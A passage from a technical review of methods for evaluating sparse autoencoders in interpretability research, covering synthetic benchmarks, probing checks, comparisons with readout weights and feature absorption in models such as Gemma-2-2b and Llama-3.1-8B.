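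Xiao and Wilson tried to predict from the activations alone whether removing the gains would help, using measures such as how much different examples overlap in direction. They fixed the predictor in advance and tested it on 12 new artificial settings with three runs each. It was correct in all 36 cases, but the new settings came from the same family of generators as the earlier ones. A similar predictor for real language models, which estimated how well latents would detect labels, had a larger average error than predicting no difference. In the artificial settings, whitening the scores gave better recovery than removing the gains in 34 of the 36 cases.

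Removing the gains does not produce neutral coordinates either. An invertible change of hidden coordinates generally changes the singular values of the readout matrix, so the gains partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The centred scores stay the same under any such change, but they include the gains. Xiao and Wilson therefore describe their method as one choice of how to measure distances.

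### The same comparison in real language models

Xiao and Wilson also compared the two kinds of training on three small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and SmolLM2-360M, whose output heads have condition numbers of about 23, 14 and 79. They tested each model on three collections of text at two levels of sparsity, for a total of 18 settings. The true directions in these models are unknown, so they measured reconstruction instead, both before the gains and on the scores.

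SAEs trained without gains explained more of the variance before the gains were applied in all 18 settings, by between 0.005 and 0.097. SAEs trained on the scores reconstructed the scores better in 17 of the 18. The error formula predicts roughly this pattern, because each kind of training minimises a different error. These results do not show which kind finds directions closer to the model's concepts.

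The result matters less for SAEs trained on the last activation, the more common practice. In all three models, the readout matrix has as many non-zero gains as the activation has dimensions, so the gain-free coordinates are a rotation of the activation. In the SmolLM2 setting with the largest improvement, explained variance before the gains was 0.543 for training on scores, 0.640 for training without gains and 0.639 for ordinary training on activations.

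Some of the differences may also shrink with more training. On a version of the Qwen2.5 head restricted to six emotion labels, the advantage of removing the gains fell from 0.020 to 0.002 when training increased from 60 to 1,000 passes over the data. That head had nearly equal gains, so this result is weak evidence about how much the larger differences in the full vocabulary would shrink.

In a separate test, Xiao and Wilson checked whether the latents could detect labels for six emotions, four news topics, and positive or negative film reviews. For each label, they picked the best latent on 600 texts and tested it on 1,200 others. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they did the same with the raw singular coordinates, the activation's components along the columns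 of V, which require no SAE.

In all 18 settings, the best raw coordinates scored higher than the average of the SAEs trained without gains. For news topics in Qwen2.5, they scored 0.849, compared with 0.705 for SAEs with eight active latents and 0.827 for SAEs with 32. The SAEs had at least as many latents as there were raw coordinates, so the raw coordinates' advantage did not come from having more candidates to choose from.

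The count of 18 makes the result look more uniform than it is. The margins range from 0.0002 to 0.184, and the smallest are well within the variation between training runs. Most scores for emotions and film reviews were also close to chance, so the news topics provide most of the evidence. Sparsity may explain part of the gap on news topics. A raw coordinate has a different value for almost every text, whereas a latent is zero for most texts and so cannot rank those against one another. The higher scores with 32 active latents fit this explanation.

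Even so, the comparison sets a useful standard. A latent that detects a label is evidence for the SAE only if it detects that label better than the coordinates available before training.

### A generator with more realistic structure

A test with sixteen directions in eight dimensions can isolate one effect, but it is much simpler than a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the 16,384 planted directions in SynthSAEBench three properties that researchers expect real concepts to have.

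The first is unequal frequency. The most common direction is present in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. On average, 34 directions are present at a time. The second is hierarchy. The generator arranges 10,880 of the directions in 128 trees, where a direction can be present only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Two directions with the same parent cannot be present together. The third is correlation. Some directions tend to occur together even if they belong to different trees.

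The planted directions also overlap. On average, a direction's largest cosine similarity with any other is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion concepts in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

The tests used five types of SAE with 4,096 atoms each. This is a quarter of the number of planted directions, chosen on the assumption that SAEs for real models also have fewer atoms than the model has concepts. Besides the matching score, the tests included an F1 score, which pairs each latent with the planted direction closest to its atom and measures how closely the latent's activity matches that direction's presence.

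Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching and F1 scores but were poor at reconstruction. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first 128 atoms alone, and also from the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but low matching and F1 scores.

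To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions while keeping the number of planted directions the same. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more, and reconstruction got worse for every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved even as it recovered the planted directions less well. Its more flexible encoder apparently used the accidental overlaps to fit the activations. Ranking these SAEs by explained variance would therefore have put one of the worst dictionaries first.

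The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent directions, so the information was available in linear form and the SAEs missed some of it.

SAEs can also get better at finding concepts' directions while getting worse at detecting the concepts. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the planted directions vary more, the matching score rose for every type of SAE, while the F1 score fell. They suggest that strong variation makes a direction stand out but makes its weak occurrences harder to tell apart from interference.

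Failure on synthetic data predicts failure on a real model only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations, for example in how much the directions overlap or how many are present at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to estimate or guess these settings.

### Grading the checks themselves

Most researchers cannot compute a matching score with the true directions, so they rely on indirect tests such as sparse probing. Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether such tests give higher scores to better SAEs. He rebuilt three tests from SAEBench with planted directions in place of human labels.

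He trained 35 SAEs, five types at seven levels of sparsity each. He also built an oracle, an SAE whose atoms are the 4,096 most frequent planted directions and whose latents equal those directions' exact strengths. Any sensible measure of quality should rank the oracle at or near the top.

For sparse probing, he made 92 yes-or-no tasks. In some, the answer depends on whether a single planted direction is present. In others, it depends on a combination, such as whether either of two directions is present, because a single human concept may correspond to several directions in a model. Other tasks use rarer directions that an SAE with 4,096 atoms is unlikely to contain. These serve as a control, since success on them should not depend on how well the SAE has learned the common directions.

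In the original **Spurious Correlation Removal** test, a researcher trains a probe to recognise a profession on texts where profession and gender always go together, so the probe can use either. The researcher then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin's version replaces profession and gender with two planted directions that can occur together.

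**Targeted Probe Perturbation** tests whether an SAE keeps similar concepts apart. A researcher trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions, then sets to zero the N latents whose removal most damages one probe. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the others. In Chanin's version, the classes are four planted directions with the same parent.

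For each test, Chanin calculated the rank correlation between the test's scores and the matching scores of the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders.

| Test | Low setting | Medium setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single directions (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
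| Sparse probing, combinations of common directions (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing follows the matching score reasonably well at every setting, and its correlation on the single-direction control tasks is much weaker, between 0.01 and 0.23. But its accuracy saturates long before the SAEs recover the true directions well. With 16 latents, accuracy on single directions was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, and a cosine of 0.56 is an angle of about 56 degrees. A probe can evidently combine several poorly aligned latents into an excellent detector, so near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence that any one atom lies along the concept. High accuracy also doesn't prove that training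 has achieved much, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random directions can match trained ones on sparse probing.

At the standard setting of N = 10 for Spurious Correlation Removal, the perfect oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though it had an exact latent for both concepts in every pair. The correlation at that setting is 0.65, which looks acceptable, but at N = 500, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

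Targeted Probe Perturbation had almost no correlation with the matching score at its standard setting, also N = 10. Its correlation was 0.42 on the control groups, which consist of directions that the SAEs should not contain. The correlation with the matching score rose at larger N, but so did the correlation on the control groups, which reached 0.71 at N = 500. The test therefore does not seem to measure recovery of the concepts in question.

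Tests on a real model support the same conclusion. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and ran the tests repeatedly during training. At N = 500, the scores on both Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that the SAEs were getting worse. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The strongest evidence against Spurious Correlation Removal involves the oracle. Chanin also points out that the test's correlation with the matching score ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the generator, for instance by making directions more frequent. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across the same variants. He attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between sparsity and the matching score in that variant. When he included the oracle and some deliberately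 damaged SAEs, the correlation stayed between 0.58 and 1.00 for sparse probing and between 0.13 and 0.64 for Spurious Correlation Removal. Even then, Spurious Correlation Removal's correlation was slightly higher than sparse probing's on the original generator and lower on the three variants, so which test follows the matching score better depends on the generator.

### Checks that ignore half of the autoencoder

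Another of Chanin's experiments shows that sparse probing does not measure the quality of an SAE's decoder. He took an existing SAE for Gemma-2-2b and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent added a different latent's atom to the reconstruction. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because the test uses only the encoder's output.

The damage would not change the matching score either, because the score compares the whole set of atoms with the reference directions, and shuffling leaves that set unchanged. An SAE could therefore do well on both sparse probing and atom matching even if none of its latents writes the concept it detects.

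Scores did fall on the tests that intervene on latents. Spurious Correlation Removal fell from 0.21 to about zero and Targeted Probe Perturbation from 0.046 to 0.004. RAVEL tests whether latents can be used to change one fact that the model predicts about something, such as a city's country, without changing others. Its score for leaving the other facts alone fell from 0.70 to 0.29. All three tests depend on the decoder, and the first two performed badly on planted data. Chanin could not check RAVEL on planted data because it needs a real language model.

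The F1 score in SynthSAEBench avoids the problem by using both the atom and the activations of each latent. It matches the latent to the planted direction closest to its atom, then tests whether the latent detects that direction. A comparison with readout weights could similarly match each atom to the class whose converted readout row is closest, then check whether the latent is active on inputs of that class.

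### What the generator takes for granted

All of these tests assume that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, each with its own strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real concepts may not have this form. For example, a concept might occupy a curved surface in activation space, with different points representing different values. No single atom could then match the concept, and pairing atoms one-to-one with reference directions would have no correct answer.

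Even if the assumption holds, the results depend on settings that nobody can measure in a real model. Xiao and Wilson changed which choice of coordinates worked better by moving the planted directions. A ranking of methods on one generator is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on a language model, unless it holds when these settings change. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better at recovering directions is stronger in this respect, because the overall pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied correlation, frequency, strength and the depth of the hierarchy.

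One clear counterexample on planted data is enough to show that a high score on a check does not guarantee true directions. The check might rank a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, or explained variance might rise while recovery falls. Passing on planted data is weaker evidence that a check works. Sparse probing, for example, could track recovery on SynthSAEBench and still fail on a real model if the labels in its datasets do not correspond to anything the model represents.

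The experiments also lack a readout trained to report the planted concepts, which matters for comparisons with readout weights. SynthSAEBench has no output head, and Xiao and Wilson's gains imitate only how strongly a head amplifies each direction, without tying any class to a planted concept. Because the planted directions are patterns and readout rows are filters, a researcher could test how well the rows predict the directions by training a head to report planted concepts, then comparing its rows with the true directions before and after converting them from filters to patterns. The probes in SynthSAEBench suggest that such a head could read most concepts very accurately, but their F1 score of 0.974 does not measure how closely a probe's weights align with the planted direction.

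## Comparisons with the output weights of trained models

Trained models have no planted directions, but a researcher can check which of their readout rows a discovery method has found.

### How the comparison works

The simplest case is an image classifier whose last activation feeds straight into the output head. The researcher then:

1. subtracts the average row from every row of the readout matrix;
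2. runs the discovery method on the last activations, without giving it access to the matrix;
3. chooses whether to compare encoder rows with the readout rows, or atoms with the rows converted into patterns;
4. calculates the cosine between every discovered direction and every row, and pairs them one to one;
5. reports the matching score and the number of classes with a close match.

Language models need a different procedure because they usually have far more tokens than an SAE has atoms. Gemma-2-2b has 256,000 tokens, while its SAEs in the public GemmaScope collection typically have 16,384 atoms per layer. One-to-one pairing would leave at least 93% of the tokens unmatched, even if every atom lay exactly along a readout row.

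Researchers therefore tend to start from the atom and use vocabulary projection. They multiply the atom by the unembedding, which gives one score per token, and look at the highest-scoring tokens. The atom might count as a match if the top token is the one that activates its latent, or if the top tokens are clearly related. Both criteria are looser than a cosine near 1, since an atom can score higher with one unembedding row than with any other and still point well away from it.

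### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In most language models, even a step v in the last activation does not change a score by exactly w·v, because the model normalises the activation before the unembedding. It divides the activation by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. A researcher can multiply the constants into the readout rows in advance, but the divisor depends on the rest of the activation, so the same atom has a larger effect on some inputs than on others.

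In earlier layers, more computation lies between the atom and the output head. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, add each layer's output to a running total. A step v made at a middle layer is therefore still part of the total at the end, but the layers in between also react to it and add changes of their own. If u is the sum of those changes, and we ignore normalisation, the score changes by

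w·v + w·u

The weights alone give w·v, the direct effect. Finding w·u requires running the model, and the result depends on the input. If w·v is 2 and w·u is −1.5, the score rises by only 0.5.

The logit lens leaves out u. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Vocabulary projection does the same with a single atom.

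The tuned lens tries to account for the remaining layers. For each layer, a researcher fits a matrix B and an offset that translate the activation before the unembedding, so that the resulting predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Atoms are then compared with the rows of WB instead of W. But B is the same for every input, so it cannot capture how the later layers' effects depend on context. B is also estimated from data, so the rows of WB are more like linear probes than weights the model uses. The language model studies below all use the unembedding without this translation.

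### Reading tokens from an SAE's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each latent's encoder row and atom with the model's own weights, using public SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each atom by the unembedding to see which output tokens it promotes, and each encoder row by the embedding (the matrix that turns an input token into the model's first activation) to see which input tokens the latent detects.

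Unlike the cosine between an atom and a readout row, these dot products do not depend on the choice of hidden coordinates, apart from the normalisation step.

Liu and Deng classified a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. For the atoms, they set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average, about 24% of latents passed in Gemma-2-2b and 26% in Gemma-2-9b. The share was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. The pattern was similar for encoder rows.

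In Llama, almost no atoms passed in the first layers, but the share rose to more than 50% in the last layer. The share of encoder rows that passed started high and became negligible after the first third of the model.

The likely reason is that Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses two separate ones. In Gemma, an atom that lies along a token's readout row also lies along that token's input vector, so a match in an early layer may show only that the SAE has found the input. In Llama, we can tell whether a latent matches the embedding or the readout, and the early latents match the embedding.

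The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. In Gemma-2-9b, the share of atoms that passed fell from 51% to 10% as Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from lenient to strict, but the shape of the curve hardly changed. They also had another language model judge whether each latent's top five tokens had a common meaning. Its judgments agreed well with the classification (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they tested only latents that had passed all three criteria or failed all three, which left out the doubtful cases.

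Liu and Deng tested whether the projection predicts what the model does by removing semantic latents one at a time. On the text that activated each latent most strongly, they measured how much removing it changed the score of the latent's top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and had an atom of similar length.

| Model and layer | Median change, semantic latents | Median change, comparison latents |
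|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9b, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9b, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

The semantic latent had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs at every layer tested. The projection therefore identifies a token that the latent affects, even in layers far from the output. However, the effects were measured at each latent's strongest activation, and the figures give the size of the change but not its direction.

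The encoder row and the atom of the same latent can also differ considerably. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9b, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama, it was well below the Gemma values. A researcher who compares only one of them with the model's weights could therefore miss a match with the other.

An atom that promotes no particular token can still affect the model's computation. Liu and Deng multiplied atoms by the weights that the next layer uses to direct attention, to find latents that should focus attention on a few other latents. Removing one of these typically changed the attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing a comparison latent. In most Gemma layers, non-semantic latents had higher attention scores than semantic ones.

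### Latents for a single token

A latent that is active on only one word is the easiest to check, because it is clear which token it should match. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such latents among 3.9 million from public SAEs for six language models.

Each latent was judged by its 20 strongest recorded activations. The second strongest had to be at least 30% below the strongest, at least 60% of the 20 had to be on forms of the same word, and the token had to be a complete word. Only 364 of the 294,912 latents across GPT-2 Small's 12 layers met these criteria, and 331 of those were in the first layer (layer 0).

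The atoms of the single-token latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.674 with the embedding of their token. For other latents, the average cosine similarity with the embedding of their most activating token was 0.392. Under vocabulary projection, the expected token ranked first for 89% of single-token latents and 12% of the others.

These two results are not fully independent, because GPT-2, like Gemma, uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. An atom close to a token's embedding is therefore also close to that token's readout row. Most of the single-token latents also come from layer 0, where attention has not yet brought in information from other words. The activation there is still close to the token's own embedding, so an SAE that finds token directions has mostly recovered the model's input.

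The average of 0.392 for other latents is also high for vectors in 768 dimensions. Cho and colleagues compared atoms with raw rather than centred embeddings, so a component shared by many embeddings may have raised both averages.

### What happens when single-token latents are removed

Cho and colleagues used only the weights to select latents for their removal experiments. A latent qualified if its atom had a cosine above 0.2 with the closest token embedding and the gap between its closest and second-closest tokens was among the largest 1% in its layer. They ran each model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, subtracted the latent's contribution wherever it was active, and recorded the average change in its token's score. As controls, they removed random latents with similar activation strengths.

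Removing the single-token latents lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

| Model | SAE collection | Layers with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9b | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1b | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1b | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 |
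| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 |

Many of these effects are tiny. The median change was −0.0024 for Gemma-2-2b with GemmaScope and −0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaScope. These figures are averages over every position where the latent was active, while Liu and Deng's much larger figures come from each latent's strongest activation.

In Gemma-2-2b, the effect of removal on the output grew with depth. With GemmaScope, the average change was −0.02 for removals in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 for those in the last quarter. But early removals changed the logit-lens readings of later layers about seven times as much as late removals did. This would be expected if later layers partly make up for early changes.

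Llama did not follow this pattern. The average change was −1.83 at layer 1 and only −0.11 at layer 30. The selection method may be partly responsible, since it compares atoms with input embeddings, which differ from the readout rows in Llama. It selected 328 latents at layer 1, 13 at layer 30 and one at the last layer.

Selecting latents by alignment could also produce the result by construction. If an atom points along a token's readout row, subtracting it directly lowers that token's score, whatever the latent represents. Cho and colleagues therefore looked for controls that had not been selected as single-token latents but whose atoms had almost the same cosine with the token. In five layers of Gemma-2-2b, the median change was about zero for 315 such controls and −0.0032 for the single-token latents. Alignment alone does not seem to explain the effect in that model.

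The evidence from Llama is weaker. In each of the four layers examined, there was typically no control with a similar cosine, so the comparison used the closest ones available, whose cosines were usually about 0.5 lower. At layer 1, removing these controls still lowered the score by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents. About two-thirds of the effect therefore appeared without a close match to the token.

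The effect of removing a matched atom also depends on the SAE. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2b, both GemmaScope and BatchTopK have an atom for the token "al", as in "et al." Removing it changed the token's score by −0.38 with GemmaScope and −2.72 with BatchTopK. Evidently, two dictionaries can match the same token in the same model but distribute its representation differently among their atoms.

Removing a LlamaScope latent usually left its token's rank in the logit lens almost unchanged, which suggests that other latents carried much of the same information. But Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and tested the other collections only on other models, so LlamaScope's different result could come from the models.

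### When a latent detects one thing and promotes another

So far we have assumed that a latent should promote the same token that activates it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is usually true. The researchers built an AI agent that writes and tests two descriptions of each latent, one of the text that activates it and one of the tokens it promotes. For the second description, the agent amplifies the latent in text where it is already active and records which tokens' scores rise and fall most.

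The agent examined 250 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2b, and both descriptions passed its tests for 215 of them. In 29% of these, the two descriptions expressed the same concept. For example, one latent responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 64%, the concepts were different but related, as with a latent that responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight". The remaining 7% had no clear connection, as with a latent in layer 0 that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

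The exact shares are uncertain because the categories require judgement. A language model helped sort the latents, and two researchers who independently labelled 40 cases agreed on only 70% of them. Even so, the result suggests that a latent's activating tokens are a poor guide to the readout rows its atom should match. A check that requires the tokens and rows to correspond could reject many latents that work correctly.

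Liu and colleagues also considered using vocabulary projection as the reference for what a latent promotes, but decided it was too unstable. They found that in early layers, the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the latent. In later layers, the projected tokens are closer to the tokens promoted by amplifying the latent. In the middle layers, neither the activating text nor the projection reliably describes what the latent promotes. Liu and colleagues do not report the projection's error rate at each layer, so the size of the problem is unclear.

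This need not conflict with Liu and Deng's removal experiments, which tested only the highest-scoring token of latents with coherent token lists. Liu and colleagues wanted to describe all the tokens that change most. A projection can identify one token that a latent affects and still miss most of the others.

### Image classifiers: reproducing the outputs

An image classifier usually has far fewer classes than a language model has tokens, so comparing every class with the discovered directions is practical. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja use the readout weights as ground truth, but they measure whether concepts reproduce the model's outputs, not whether the concepts match the rows of the weight matrix.

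The methods they study explain each class with a few directions and a number for the importance of each. Kumar and Ahuja's test, SURF, uses these to predict the class's score:

ŝ = α₁(v₁·h) + α₂(v₂·h) + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the discovered directions, and α₁, α₂ and so on are their importances. The real head fits the same formula with a single direction per class. Apart from the constant in b, the score for a class is w·h, so the direction is w scaled to length one and its importance is the length of w. The readout weights are therefore a perfect explanation, and SURF should give them an error of zero.

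Kumar and Ahuja used this to check SURF on ResNet-50, an image classifier they had fine-tuned on photographs of about 100 kinds of object. They started with the real weights, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the directions as well. The main measure is the share of probability that must move between classes to make the predicted probabilities match the real ones.

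| Directions | Importances | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.000 | 100% |
| Real | Random | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| Random | Random | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Two older tests failed this check. One gave a perfect result even when the importances were random, because it does not use them. The other trains a small network to turn the concepts back into an activation. With the original training procedure, the top class agreed for only 9% of images when the explanation was perfect, but for 98% when it was random. Evidently, a flexible enough network can recover the right class from almost any set of directions.

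They then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, each with five concepts per class. SAEs had the lowest probability error, at 0.195, followed by two methods that represent each concept as a subspace instead of a single direction, at 0.384 and 0.426. The other four had errors between 0.628 and 0.932. A method can match the model's top class despite a large probability error. ICE, which is based on non-negative matrix factorisation, did so for 98.9% of images with an error of 0.628.

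Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods explains the final layer faithfully. One reason they give is that most of the methods learn a class's directions only from images of that class, so the directions work poorly on other images. Adding concepts did not reliably help. SAEs improved at first, but then their errors went up and down.

However, a method could find every readout row exactly and still fail SURF because it assigns them the wrong importances. In the table above, the real readout directions with random importances score almost as badly as random directions.

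Conversely, a method can reproduce the score perfectly without finding any concept that closely matches the readout row. This can happen when the row combines several concepts and the method finds them all, with the right importances. Matching the rows and reproducing the outputs are therefore separate tests, and SURF's results cannot show how many class rows the seven methods found.

### Image classifiers: using class weights to find concepts

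Doumanoglou and colleagues use the network's weights during discovery rather than to check the results afterward. Their method learns a filter and a pattern for each concept without trying to reconstruct the activations.

The method starts by treating filters as yes-or-no detectors for small regions of an image. Training encourages each region to activate only a few detectors and penalises detectors that respond to too many regions. The method also estimates the patterns during training, using the regions where each detector finds its concept.

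Another part of the training objective uses the layers above the one under study. It favours directions for which activations that leave the concept detectors undecided also leave the network's prediction undecided. This is meant to find concepts that influence the prediction, not just ones that are easy to detect. Because those layers help choose the directions, agreement between the directions and the layers is not independent evidence.

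Doumanoglou and colleagues use the resulting pairs to calculate how much a concept in one part of an image contributes to a class. They calculate a coefficient from the class's weight vector and the concept's pattern, then multiply it by the concept's strength at that location, as measured by the filter. A concept can therefore contribute strongly to a class even if its pattern has a low cosine similarity with the class's weight vector.

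The method recovered the planted pairs of directions in tests on artificial data. On real image networks, it often scored substantially better than PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation on measures of interpretability, including how well the filters picked out labelled concepts. People supplied these labels, so the result is evidence that the filters detect recognisable concepts, but not that they match the network's readout rows.

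### Interpreting matches and misses

At the last activation, if an encoder row closely matches a centred readout row, the latent detects nearly what the output head reads for that class. If an atom matches a converted row, the latent writes the change that usually goes with that class score. Both matches together are much stronger evidence than either alone, because an SAE can attach the right atoms to the wrong latents.

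When a method misses a readout row at the last activation, it may have failed to find the direction, or the researcher may have compared a pattern with a filter. The class may also depend on several concepts that the method correctly separated. To test this last possibility, a researcher can check whether a weighted sum of a few encoder rows reproduces the readout row on new data. The number of encoder rows has to stay small, because a large dictionary can usually reproduce any row with enough latents.

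At a middle layer, a match shows that the atom would raise the token's score if the later layers didn't counteract it. In a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, the match may occur only because the input token is still present in the activation. Repeating the comparison in a model with separate matrices, as Liu and Deng did with Llama, helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

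If an atom from a middle layer matches none of the output weights, that is very weak evidence against its being a real concept. The atom may direct attention, or later layers may transform it into something the output head can use. Counting such atoms as failures would favour methods that find token directions over methods that find the intermediate steps of a computation.

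## Comparisons with linear probes and supervised dictionaries

Linear probes and supervised dictionaries can be fitted at any layer and for any labelled concept, unlike readout rows. But the directions they produce depend on the labels and the fitting method as well as on the model.

### From text labels to board positions

For each of 61 labelled tasks, Gao and colleagues tested only whether some latent could predict the label. On GPT-4, the best latents improved throughout training, even though training used no labels. They also beat the best single coordinates of the raw activation. On GPT-2 Small, the scores rose and then fell as the number of active latents increased. These results suggest that SAE training moves latents towards recognisable concepts, at least for the tasks they chose.

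Board games make the choice of labels less arbitrary, because the moves fully determine the position. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used this in 2024 to evaluate SAEs with chess and Othello, as *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes. Their two scores are coverage, which is the share of predefined board properties that the SAE captures, and board reconstruction, which measures how well the whole position can be recovered from the latents.

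Venhoff and colleagues caution that results from games may not carry over to other tasks or to realistic models. A game's rules also don't determine how a model represents the position. A model might record a piece as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, and a check against colours would then miss a concept that the SAE had correctly found.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues chose a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They fitted one linear probe per letter to the activations at the new word. For each probe, they found the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weights. Encoder rows and probe weights are both filters, so this avoids comparing a filter with a pattern. Usually one latent, or at most a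 couple, stood out clearly.

In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 stood out as a detector of words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, so "starts with S" seems a reasonable description of it. But it stays at zero on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues investigated what latent 1085 was doing:

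1. Its atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510.
2. It was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction to the activation.
3. Removing it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did.
4. When they first erased the part of its atom that lay along the probe's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

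The "short" latent had therefore taken over signalling the S, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. The last step also supports using the probe as a reference, because if the model read the letter along a very different direction, erasing the probe's direction would have left most of the effect in place.

Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose a broad concept and a narrow one lie along perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and the narrow concept never appears without the broad one. When both are present with strength 1, the activation is p + c. An SAE with atoms p and c needs both latents at 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the second atom is (p + c)/√2 instead, that latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the broad latent switches off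 whenever the narrow concept appears.

Chanin and colleagues observed this in a small artificial example with four perpendicular directions and four latents. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the broad latent developed this gap, and the narrow latent's atom mixed both directions.

Comparing atoms would largely miss the problem. In the example with p and c, the broad latent's atom has a cosine of 1 with p, even though the latent misses every case where c is present. The narrow latent detects c without error, but its atom is a worse match, with a cosine of only 0.71 to c. The matching score is 0.85.

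Absorption is easier to see in the encoder. An encoder row without an offset must point at least 45 degrees away from p to respond to p but not to p + c. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder row and its atom could help detect absorption, though a mismatch can have other causes.

### What the absorption metric assumes

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first use sparse probing to find the main latents for each letter. They add another latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, which allows for harmless splits such as separate latents for "L" and "l". They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents.

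For each of these words, they estimate the effect of removing each active latent separately. They count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has an atom whose cosine with the probe is above 0.025, and if that effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

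"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and SAEs trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. This is evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary will eventually give each concept its own reliable latent.

The metric uses the probe both to identify the missed words and to supply the direction that another latent may have absorbed. If the probe also fails on a word, the metric cannot detect absorption there. The cosine threshold of 0.025 is also very low, since about one random direction in nine would exceed it in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the effect of removing the latent, not from its alignment with the probe.

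The removal test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer. The metric also does not count cases where several latents absorb the letter together or where the main latent is active but too weak, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates absorption.

### Building a dictionary from labels

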